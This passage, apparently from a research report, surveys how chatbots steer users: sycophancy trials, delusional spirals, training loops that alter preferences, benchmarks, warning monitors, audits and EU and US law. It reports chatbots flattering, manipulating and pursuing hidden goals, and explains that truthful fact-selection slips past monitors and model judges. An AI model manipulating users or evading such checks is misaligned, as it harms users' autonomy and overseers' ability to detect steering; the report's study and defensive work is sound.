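A sycophantic chatbot has a very high β, because it takes the user's side almost at once. Even though it only repeats what users already think, its agreement can change what they expect from a conversation and whom they turn to for advice.

In the three-week trial mentioned earlier, published in May 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 1,400 US adults and analysed data from 1,364. They randomly assigned participants to an AI that affirmed their views, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. They had to add a second step to remove validating language from the neutral version's replies, because the underlying model, GPT-4o, tended to agree with users by default.

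Participants shifted slightly from friends and family towards the agreeable AI as a source of advice, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) compared with the neutral version. They felt increasingly understood by the agreeable AI over the three weeks, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70), but spent as much time with other people as before.

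The trial gives little support to the idea that agreement steadily inflates people's confidence. Participants with the agreeable AI were more certain of their views than those whose AI challenged them, but no more certain than those with the neutral one, and they scored the same as the neutral group on intellectual humility. Some apparent effects of flattery may therefore come from the absence of disagreement, which could explain why the choice of comparison matters so much in this research. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one sycophantic conversation made people's political views more extreme or left them less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. Their own one-conversation test, with 1,099 people and a neutral AI for comparison, did not find that people blamed the other person more.

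Operators may find it more useful that people with the agreeable AI expressed stronger intentions to act on its advice, and that people liked it. In another experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and were no more likely than people who chose another version to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

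This makes it harder to pursue a hidden objective. A chatbot that agrees with users about everything is popular but can't promote a sponsored fund, and repeatedly defending the fund may annoy them. The obvious compromise would be to agree with users about their friends, habits and politics, and disagree only about the fund. The trial did not test whether goodwill earned on one subject carries over to another.

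### How agreement can become a spiral

The two-way model above cannot explain why some people have reportedly come to hold bizarre beliefs after long conversations with chatbots that apparently had no goal except to please. In the model, the user always ends up somewhere between their original belief and the operator's goal, so without a goal nobody could become more extreme than they were at the start.

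*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice, and he cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 such cases.

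*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages in the logs it studied ascribed grand significance to the user, and 36.3% rephrased what the user had said. The chatbots often combined the two, restating an idea in a more ambitious form and then praising it. One user's passing thought about whether an AI could feel stillness became "a huge potential angle" in research and philosophy. The logs cannot show whether the praise caused the delusions, or how often people receive similar praise without harm.

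Chandra and colleagues used a mathematical model to test whether agreement alone could produce a spiral. Their simulated user is unsure about a statement that is in fact true, such as "vaccines are safe". In each round, the user voices an opinion, choosing a side with a probability equal to their current confidence in it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of supporting the statement, and reports one. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

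An impartial chatbot picks one of the two pieces of evidence at random, so 40% of its reports point the wrong way and the user usually learns the truth. A sycophantic one picks whichever piece best supports the opinion the user has just voiced. If that opinion is false, the chatbot can support it without inventing anything whenever at least one piece is misleading, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If the opinion is true, the chatbot reports misleading evidence only when both pieces are misleading, which happens 16% of the time.

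A user with confidence *p* in the falsehood will therefore receive misleading evidence with this probability:

0.64p + 0.16(1 − p)

The result passes one half when *p* is about 0.71. The next fact will probably correct the user if *p* is lower than that, but if *p* is higher, it will probably mislead them further and make them more likely to voice the false opinion again. A few unlucky rounds early on can therefore start a spiral, even though the chatbot has no preference for either side and every fact it reports is true.

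Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident in the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations when the chatbot was always sycophantic and could invent evidence. Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered the rate, but it was still higher than with an impartial chatbot, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

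The researchers then simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often this happened. These users were much harder to mislead, especially when sycophancy was frequent enough to be obvious, but moderate sycophancy still caused some spirals. A chatbot that selected true facts misled these wary users more effectively than one that invented facts, probably because selection was harder to detect. The same would apply to an operator with a hidden objective, who would also have the advantage of always selecting facts for the same side.

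Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist the chatbot's influence. That limit holds only within their model, where the user hears nothing except what the chatbot reports. Real users can read a newspaper or ask a doctor, and many hold their opinions more stubbornly than Bayes' rule allows. The result is most relevant to people who have stopped checking with anyone else. Dohnány and colleagues call the general process "bidirectional belief amplification" and similarly expect the worst effects where a chatbot's tendency to agree combines with a vulnerable user's biases and growing isolation.

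### Loops that pass through training

Users can also influence a chatbot through the data that developers collect for training. The change then outlasts the conversation and reaches other people.

*How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) reports experiments with 1,401 people. AI systems tended to exaggerate biases in human judgement, and people who then worked with a biased system became more biased themselves, by a larger amount than when they interacted with other people. The paper describes how small errors can grow into much larger ones through this loop. Participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them.

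The Debrief reports that people were influenced less when the researchers told them that the AI's judgements came from another person. Such a label made little difference in the conspiracy experiment described earlier, perhaps because those participants could assess the chatbot's arguments. People given only a verdict have to rely on the reputation of its source. Glickman and Sharot also found that accurate systems improved people's judgement, so the loop can benefit users.

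These experiments tested perceptual, emotional and social judgements, not political opinions or purchases. But a company that regularly retrained its chatbot on users' conversations could create a similar loop. If it instructed the chatbot to slant its answers and some users adopted the slant, their later messages would carry it back into the training data. The company could then remove the instruction and keep part of its effect.

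Training a system on users' approval raises a related problem, because the system can earn approval by changing what users approve of. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that most training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. They study what happens when the system's actions can alter those preferences.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob does not want to see them and rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. After three steps the total is +100 and rising. A system trained to maximise Bob's satisfaction at each moment would therefore convert him, although he would have objected at the start. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues described earlier, models learned to win approval from simulated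 users by manipulating them.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences can be just as troublesome. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded his preferences, the system's best strategy is to keep him one, and to convert him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Judging by Bob's final preferences is worse still, since the system can then do anything to him that he will later approve of. They compare this to the common practice of training language models on people's ratings of finished replies.

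Training a system to consider only the next step does not solve the problem either. It removes the reward for slowly changing users, but it also leaves out the long-term harm of some kinds of influence. Such a system will choose clickbait, because the user's disappointment comes later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals lets the system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every preference the person might come to have. In Bob's case, this rule prevents the system from acting at all. It would probably also stop a tutor from interesting a bored pupil in mathematics if the pupil would currently rather be left alone.

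These examples are thought experiments with invented scores, so they do not measure how often real systems alter preferences, but they show why users' satisfaction is poor evidence that an operator has treated them well. An operator could truthfully say that users who adopted the promoted opinion are glad they did. To judge the steering, we would also need to know what those users wanted beforehand and whether they would have changed their minds without the chatbot.

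### What trials, chat logs and simulations can show

No single method can follow these loops from beginning to end. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares the three main ways of studying people's long-term use of chatbots. The table summarises that comparison and adds an example of each method from this section.

| Method | What it can show | Main weaknesses | Example |
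|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Whether a particular behaviour by the chatbot causes a change in people | Participants drop out, know that researchers are watching, and usually take part for only a few weeks | Ibrahim and colleagues |
| Field data, such as chat logs | What people and chatbots say to each other in ordinary use | Other events may explain a change, and companies hold most of the data | *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* |
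| Simulated users | What might happen in long or dangerous conversations, without exposing anyone to them | Simulated people become unrealistic over long periods and may act out stereotypes | Chandra and colleagues |

Trials are the best way to estimate how much a chatbot influences people, because researchers can assign the chatbot's stance at random. But trials are poorly suited to studying delusional spirals, which are probably too rare to appear among a thousand participants and too harmful to induce on purpose. Chat logs can contain such cases, but the users chose their own chatbot and subject. If a user grows more extreme while the chatbot grows more agreeable, the logs alone may not show which change led to the other.

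Simulations are useful for studying how the chatbot responds, since researchers can send it the same argument thousands of times. They are much less reliable for studying how people respond. Many use a language model to play the user, and Jiang's result suggests that a model gives way in an argument more readily than a person does. Two chatbots could therefore reach agreement where a human user would not. Chandra and colleagues avoid this by representing the user with a formula, but their conclusions then depend on that formula.

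Timing is a further difficulty for all three methods. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. Ten mentions in one conversation may be curiosity about the subject, but one a week for ten weeks may be a sign of serious trouble. Similarly, ten arguments for a fund in one evening could have quite a different effect from ten spread over a year. Researchers who record only the number of messages would treat these cases as equal.

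Mitchell and colleagues suggest using methods from the study of dynamic systems to calculate how fast something is changing and look for the point at which the change begins to accelerate. The 71% threshold in the spiral example is one such point. To find one in real users, researchers would need to know what people believed at many times, and chat logs rarely include belief ratings. A language model could estimate beliefs from the messages, but people often argue for things they only half believe, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates are weak unless researchers validate them.

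A study of two-way steering could ask volunteers to share their ordinary chat logs and answer a short survey every week, while researchers randomly varied the chatbot's goal and how readily it conceded points. Further surveys after the steering stopped would show how far people returned to their original opinions. However, participants would have to agree in advance to possible manipulation, and knowing that they might be manipulated may make them argue back more than an operator's customers would.

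## Detecting steering and protecting users

People can look for steering in three places: the text a chatbot writes, the beliefs of those who read it, and the system behind it, including its instructions, training and internal calculations. To test the mortgage chatbot that left out the exit charge, someone could ask it about hundreds of mortgages and count how often it put the sponsored lender first. A survey of its customers might show that few knew about the charge. An auditor with access to the system prompt could read the instruction. Almost nobody outside the company can inspect the system, but anyone who can use the chatbot can test its text.

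### Scoring a chatbot's replies

A taxonomy such as the CDT's lists patterns that could occur, and a benchmark measures how often models produce them, using a fixed set of prompts and a scoring rule. *DarkBench* covers six categories: brand bias, sycophancy, harmful content, attempts to keep the user coming back, claims to human feelings or experiences, and "sneaking". Sneaking means making additions or changes the user did not ask for without making that clear, such as softening an essay's conclusion in a summary.

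DarkBench tested 14 models with prompts written by hand and others generated by language models, then used another model to judge the replies. On average, 48% of the prompts produced a dark pattern, and the figure for sneaking was 79%. The prompts were designed to bring out these behaviours, so the percentages do not show how often they occur in everyday conversations.

*DarkBench+*, which Yaowen Liu and colleagues published in 2026, extends the benchmark to ten categories and 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. One new category, "asymmetry abuse", resembles Dark AI. It covers replies that exploit a user's admitted lack of knowledge to recommend something that benefits the developer or a third party. Another covers evasive answers. The other two new categories apply only to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They cover working that claims false authority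 or uses misleading logic.

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 models. Three models judged by majority vote whether each reply contained a dark pattern, and human experts checked a sample of about 23%. The average rate was 28% in Chinese and 29% in English. In English, Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, at 12%, and Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B had the highest, at 44%. Attempts to keep the user coming back appeared in about three-quarters of the replies to prompts on that subject, whereas claims to have human feelings appeared in 2 to 4%. The researchers left out prompts that a model refused to answer, so the score of a model that often refuses reflects only the prompts it answered. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the results may not hold for their successors.

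Using models as judges is cheap, but two of the three judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also among the models tested and could have favoured themselves. The scores show no clear sign of this, since GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-4.1 but Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A bigger worry is that three models trained in similar ways may all misclassify flattery as courtesy, which a majority vote cannot correct.

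Some evidence suggests that a model judge can underrate steering. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, human raters scored a small sample of conversations for how far the chatbot pursued a hidden goal. Chatbots that had such a goal averaged 4.5 out of 5 from the human raters, but only 2.2 from a model given the same instructions.

Benchmarks also usually test a model without the instructions that operators add. When The New York Times tested Grok, the version sold to businesses gave much more neutral answers than the one on X. A benchmark run on the business version would not have detected the slant in the answers X's users saw.

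### Whether manipulative text changes beliefs

*The Hidden Puppet Master*, published in March 2026, tests whether text that looks manipulative is the text that changes people's minds. It introduces PUPPET, a dataset of conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the US and the UK. Participants chose an everyday question, such as whether mental health apps help people, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the chatbot for five to ten turns. For the question about apps, the statement was that paid mental health tools are generally more effective than free practices.

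The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six versions of the chatbot. Four had a hidden incentive, harmful in two versions and prosocial in the other two, and a list of tactics they could use, such as guilt or appeals to authority. With a lonely user, for example, a harmful incentive might be to make the person dependent on the chatbot, and a prosocial one might be to encourage healthy ways of coping. The remaining two versions gave balanced advice. Half of the six versions also received a profile of the participant.

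Ratings changed by 15.7 points on average, counting movement in either direction. A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that someone moved towards the belief it favoured. A replication with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced almost the same average change.

The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation using prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation, and compared the scores with how much each person's belief changed. Of the nine measures, a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot had been correlated best with belief change, at only 0.137. The others, which included ratings of truthfulness and fairness and checks for manipulative language, had correlations close to zero.

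How manipulative a chatbot's text looks may not match how much it changes a user's beliefs. Suppose two chatbots want users to believe that paid mental health apps are better than free methods. The first tells a user that they owe it to their family to stop making excuses and subscribe. The user finds this insulting, and their rating stays at 40. The second describes three paid apps in detail, cites a favourable trial of each and covers breathing exercises, a free method, in one flat sentence. The user's rating rises to 65. A detector would flag the first chatbot but probably not the second. Google DeepMind's experiment also suggests this mismatch, since adding manipulative cues to a covert goal often made no detectable difference to beliefs.

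However, the detectors could have identified manipulation correctly despite the low correlation. The comparison included people who had talked to the balanced versions, and balanced advice can change beliefs too. If a detector correctly found no manipulation in those conversations, its results would not predict how much those people's beliefs changed.

Models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the change directly. Four models received the transcript, the statement and the participant's first rating, and predicted the second rating. Correlations between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the participant's demographics and personality scores clearly helped only one of the four.

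These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.137. The researchers scored the detectors only on the size of the change, but scored the predictors on its direction as well. The predictors also had the first rating, which by itself helps predict the change. Someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up, and extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again. A fairer comparison would show how well the first rating predicts the change without the conversation.

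The predictions were also too inaccurate to use on individuals. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, was wrong by 14.3 points on average. Guessing that no rating would change would have given an average error of about 15.7 points, and two of the other models did no better.

Even a perfect measure of belief change would not show whether a chatbot had steered its user. A user may become less keen on risky investments because a chatbot explained the risks honestly, or because it was promoting a sponsored savings account. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to compare the chatbot with a version that has no hidden goal.

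### What users recognise

Shi and colleagues interviewed 34 people about which dark patterns they notice. Each participant read 11 short scenarios based on real incidents. Every scenario had two replies, one with a dark pattern and one without, and the interviewer asked whether either felt manipulative or deceptive.

Participants were best at spotting replies that broke an obvious rule or had a commercial purpose. Of the 34 participants, 31 objected to a chatbot that turned a role-play with a 14-year-old sexual, 31 objected to unrequested product recommendations, and 29 recognised a chatbot that posed as a licensed counsellor. Only 19 noticed a needlessly long answer, 17 excessive flattery, and 15 a reply that drew on undisclosed sources.

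People missed the subtler patterns mostly because they took them for ordinary help. They saw long answers as thorough and praise as polite. One participant used the word "heart-warming" to describe a reply that congratulated a user on stopping their medication. Others focused on whether the reply answered the question, or assumed that the model's judgement was better than their own.

The paper reports that participants recognised 310 of the 374 dark patterns they saw (83%), but also that the average participant recognised about 7.5 of 11 (68%). These figures conflict, possibly because the higher one includes patterns that participants recognised only after the interviewer had defined them.

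In 57 of the 310 cases where participants recognised a pattern, they still preferred the manipulative reply. This happened in about a third of flattery cases, but in only one of 31 brand promotion cases. Users can enjoy a compliment, whereas an unrequested product link mainly benefits the seller.

These recognition rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Participants could compare each reply with a neutral one, and the interviewer had asked them to look for manipulation. They were all under 30 and used chatbots regularly. The product scenario was also blatant, because the chatbot responded to a question about which colour of light helps people sleep with a list of lamps and prices. In the e-book experiment, where people saw only one chatbot's advice, few could name the books it had favoured.

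### A monitor that warns during the conversation

If users often miss steering, software could watch for it. *AI Watchdog*, from August 2026, describes a prototype in which a cartoon dog sits beside the chat window. A separate model checks each exchange for five of DarkBench's categories. When it finds one, the dog barks, names the suspected pattern and asks the user a question about the reply. The monitor doesn't change the chatbot's text or tell the user what to choose.

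The researchers tested it on 150 Americans, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation about social media. The chatbot's script called for ten dark patterns, each followed by a decision. In one case, it praised a hotel although a nearby one was cheaper and better rated. The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups of 30 and measured how often they followed the steered recommendations.

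| Protection | Steered recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on dark patterns beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of one | 59.3% |
| Warning that the user could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning made a statistically significant difference. Half of the people without protection chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who had this warning. The researchers had expected the compulsory written reply to work best because it would make people think, but it did not. However, its results did not differ significantly from those of the dismissable warning, and groups of 30 are too small to rank the methods.

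Participants could also flag any message they thought contained a dark pattern. Four out of five flagged none of the scripted ones, and the warnings did not increase flagging. The researchers conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate. Alternatively, people may have seen little point in flagging a message the dog had already barked at.

Users may follow a recommendation even if the dark pattern had no effect on them. Participants accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with a compliment, but nobody received the same suggestions without the compliment, so participants may have accepted some because they were good ideas. The decisions were also hypothetical, so nobody had to pay for the hotel.

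In the group with dismissable warnings, about one in three of the monitor's alarms was false. On average, it missed 1.3 of the ten scripted patterns and raised 4.1 alarms on the 18 replies that were supposed to be clean. Some of those 4.1 alarms may have been correct, because the chatbot improvised its wording, but human coders found a dark pattern in only 2% of the supposedly clean replies they checked.

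False alarms would be a much worse problem in a chatbot that rarely manipulates. If ten in every 1,000 replies contained a dark pattern and the monitor performed as it did in the experiment, it would catch about nine of them and raise about 224 false alarms. Users would soon learn to ignore the warnings. The experiment also measured success only on steered recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the warnings put people off good advice.

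A monitor has to read every message, including private ones. The researchers want it to run on the user's own device, though the prototype sent conversations to a server they controlled. They also recommend independent audits, because a monitor that changes people's decisions without making them more aware of manipulation could itself be used to steer them.

### Telling users the hidden goal

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, from October 2026, tests a more detailed warning. The paper's interface, DISARM, tells users after the chatbot's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag below each reply that uses a manipulative tactic labels the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users can open the reply to see the phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name, how it might affect them and the hidden incentive it may serve. A summary keeps count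 across the whole conversation.

The researchers had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as pushing someone who had asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half used DISARM. Those who didn't moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, while those who did moved 3.3 points, or 78% less.

DISARM seems to have worked better than some simpler warnings. In the e-book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels had little effect, and warnings about biased autocomplete had none. DISARM may have worked better because it attaches the warning to a particular phrase and names the goal behind it. A reader can then discount that phrase without working out which parts of the advice to distrust. However, the researchers tested all of DISARM's features together, so they cannot say which one mattered. Some participants may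 also have reported less change because they did not want to admit that a chatbot they knew was manipulative had influenced them.

Even with the warnings displayed, participants showed no resistance in 40.5% of the 1,927 messages the researchers classified. They disputed the chatbot's arguments in 28.4% of messages, for example by asking for sources, but challenged its motives in only 4.6%. Participants who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's goal. Resistance may have protected people, or those who were already unconvinced may have argued more.

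People who used DISARM trusted the chatbot less. On a seven-point scale, agreement that it had good intentions averaged 3.5 with DISARM and 5.0 without it. This lower trust was reasonable, since the chatbot was trying to harm them. But by the end of the study, after the researchers had revealed the hidden goal, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than before, and the belief that such assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further among people who had used DISARM. The researchers also worry that a protective interface could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot, when the best response might be to leave.

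The main limitation is that DISARM's warnings relied on the chatbot disclosing its own tactics, not on detecting them in the text. At each turn, the chatbot first wrote a plan naming the tactic and incentive it would use, and the interface displayed them. In an earlier test, a model used to identify the tactics from the text alone hardly agreed with human readers (κ of 0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Two human readers agreed only moderately with each other (κ of 0.35 to 0.49).

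By contrast, AI Watchdog's two human coders reached 0.78. Their task was easier because there were only five categories and the chatbot was scripted to produce a clear example of each. DISARM's chatbot chose among 17 tactics and was meant to be subtle. An operator who wanted to avoid detection would use a chatbot more like DISARM's.

DISARM shows how much a warning could help when it is based on accurate information about the chatbot. It does not show the effect of wrong warnings, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. A test of this could attach the same warning tags to an honest chatbot and measure how much good advice people reject.

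### What an audit of the system could find

An auditor who can read a chatbot's instructions does not have to infer its purpose from its replies. Someone who read 100 of the covert chatbot's conversations in the basic income experiment would have seen three or four brief remarks about the policy and might not have suspected anything. The system prompt contained instructions on which side to argue and when to mention the policy. An auditor would need the text that the model actually received, not just a published prompt.

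To detect steering that comes from training, the auditor would need the example conversations, the reward and the company's own test results. If the investing chatbot earned a reward for each new account in one fund, the auditor would find this in the training records even if every reply sounded balanced.

Those records would also help the auditor choose better tests. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, models learned to manipulate only the 2% of simulated users who responded well to it. A test with 100 randomly chosen users would miss all such users about 13% of the time (0.98^100), and if it included one or two, the auditor might mistake their strange conversations for errors. An auditor who knew that the company trained on users' approval could create test users who reward flattery and see how the chatbot treated them.

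Steering vectors require a different check. If the original model is available, as it is for open-weight models, the auditor could run the same text through the original and the operator's version and compare their activations. The activations would match up to the layer where the operator added the vector. At that layer, they would differ by the same amount at every word.

A preference trained into the model's parameters is harder to find. An auditor would have to compare the model's activations for replies that show the preference with those for replies that don't, and an auditor with no reason to suspect a particular fund would not know which replies to collect.

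The reasoning that some models display is also an unreliable guide to whether they are steering users. Grok's displayed reasoning revealed an instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, but finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence that a model isn't steering. *DarkBench+* cites research showing that displayed reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. In its own tests, about 27% of prompts designed to elicit misleading reasoning did so.

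Access to this evidence is very uneven.

| Who is looking | What they can usually examine | What they usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| User | Their own conversations | The system prompt, the training and other people's conversations |
| Outside researcher | Replies to test questions, and the parameters of open-weight models | The operator's instructions, rewards and chat logs |
| Business renting a model | Its own system prompt, interface and logs | The developer's training data and rewards |
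| Developer | Training records, parameters and activations | What others do with copies of its open-weight models |
| Auditor invited by a company | Whatever the company agrees to show | Whatever it withholds |

Auditors would need access from the company that runs the chatbot, and that company may be doing the steering. It could show an auditor a version of the chatbot that doesn't steer users, or leave out a contract with an advertiser. An audit is more convincing if the auditor can choose which records to inspect and confirm that the model under test is the one customers use.

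Full access would also let an auditor separate steering from honest advice. The auditor could remove a suspected instruction for a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers, then compare how beliefs or purchases changed in the two halves. Velez and colleagues could make this kind of comparison because they ran the platform themselves. Outsiders cannot do so with a commercial chatbot unless the company cooperates.

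## What laws and company rules forbid

A regulator can order a company to hand over records that an outside researcher would never see, but only if the company's conduct might break a law. Legislators wrote many of the laws that apply to Dark AI for other purposes, such as preventing false advertising or protecting children. The main exception is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025.

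### The EU ban, element by element

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions hold. Someone must place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

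*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains how regulators should read these words, but it does not bind the courts. It favours a narrow reading, partly because a breach carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission's first draft of the Act covered subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament's amendments added the other two, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The additions matter for chatbots because most of the guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques are sounds and images too faint or brief to notice. One example that does fit text is "misdirection", which means drawing attention to some content so that people miss other content. The mortgage chatbot hid the exit charge in much the same way.

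Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting biases or emotional weak points. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Both categories can include tactics that a model learned in training without anyone intending it. The ban does not cover incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions, and it may not cover ordinary hallucinations either.

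An investigator can rely on either purpose or effect, and does not have to prove that the company meant to cause harm. An instruction to play on users' fears is evidence of purpose. If the investigator finds no such document, they can still try to show the effect.

The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The European Commission borrows from consumer law to interpret this test. Regulators consider how the practice would probably affect an average person, and need not prove that it changed anybody's decision. If the manipulation is highly personalised, they can consider its effect on the individual. Under consumer law, accurate information can also mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way, so a chatbot might break the ban without saying anything false.

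The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. To decide whether it is significant, regulators should consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. Short-lived effects count for less unless they happen often. *Recital 29*, in the Act's preamble, also includes harms that build up over time. A plausible causal link must connect the technique to the behaviour and the behaviour to the harm.

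Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but does not list loneliness or grief. The ban requires significant harm but not a manipulative technique.

### Three chatbots under Article 5

The first example is a companion app that answers every goodbye with a plea not to leave. The plea works through guilt, so it probably meets the technique condition, and the guidelines give a similar example of a companion that uses emotional cues to make people dependent. The experiments on farewells show that such replies make people stay, but only briefly. To show significant harm, a regulator would need evidence that repeated pleas lead to something worse, such as dependence or withdrawal from friends, and so far that evidence is weak.

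The app would therefore probably fall below the harm threshold if its users were adults. This would be less likely if they were 12, because under the guidelines, harm that is minor for most people may be significant for children.

The mortgage chatbot is a stronger case. Suppose it operated in Ireland and its user ended up the equivalent of £7,300 worse off, counting both the exit charge and the lower monthly payments. That loss could well be significant. The argument would be about causation, because the operator could say that the borrower would have chosen the lower rate anyway. The operator's own records might settle this if they showed what similar borrowers chose when the chatbot did mention the charge.

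The ban would not cover a hidden sponsor behind a cheap e-book, however many copies were sold. Under the guidelines, the number of people affected is relevant, but the effect on individuals must be significant in each case, so a regulator could not simply add up small losses. Ordinary consumer law works better here because the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has no threshold of significant harm. It forbids traders to hide the commercial intent of a practice if this is likely to change a consumer's decision.

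Covert political steering would be the hardest case to bring under Article 5. If an operator instructed a general-purpose chatbot to favour one party whenever taxes came up, the instruction would be good evidence of the objective, and under the guidelines distortion can extend to how people form opinions. But the article also requires a decision, such as a vote, and resulting harm. It is hard to argue that voting for a different party harms the voter's health or finances. The guidelines mention broader harm to society mainly as something that can compound harm to individuals.

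Causation would also be hard to prove. If the effect were as small and uncertain as in the field experiment on basic income, a regulator could not identify which voters, if any, had changed their minds. EU rules on political advertising, which have applied since October 2025, might require a label naming the sponsor if a party had paid for the slant. They would be harder to apply to an owner who slanted a chatbot out of personal conviction.

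### Amendments, enforcement and two proposals

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 5, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept the ban on manipulation. The amendments delayed the duties on high-risk systems and banned AI that generates non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The new bans have applied since 2 December (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). The amendments also gave the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, a larger enforcement role (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

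On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Article 10 would forbid traders from designing or operating online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Unlike Article 5 of the AI Act, it would not require significant harm. It would also cover a chatbot on a shop's own website, which a similar rule in the Digital Services Act would not, because that rule applies only to online platforms.

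The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would blacklist deceptive designs, and the Commission could extend the list without new legislation, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover where the Commission itself enforces the rules. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the draft restricts only the profiling of minors and the use of sensitive categories of data.

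The draft EU Digital Fairness Act counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). Under that definition, a companion chatbot that pressured someone to keep chatting would be interfering with a decision that consumer law protects, even if it sold nothing in that conversation. The proposal would also let users turn off addictive features, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act*. It would do little about political steering, because it covers commercial practices.

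The Commission had already proposed the EU KIDS Act in September. Chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they also could not reuse what a child told them in earlier conversations, except for safety. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) writes that a bot that acts upset when a child leaves falls in the grey area between attachment and dependency. Roeingh also notes that the draft does not expressly address training, which can produce such behaviour.

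These are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). Both are still proposals. If the Digital Fairness Act passes as drafted, companies will have 12 months to comply after it enters into force.

### Federal and state rules in the United States

The FTC's main power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, and leaving out information can be deceptive too. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

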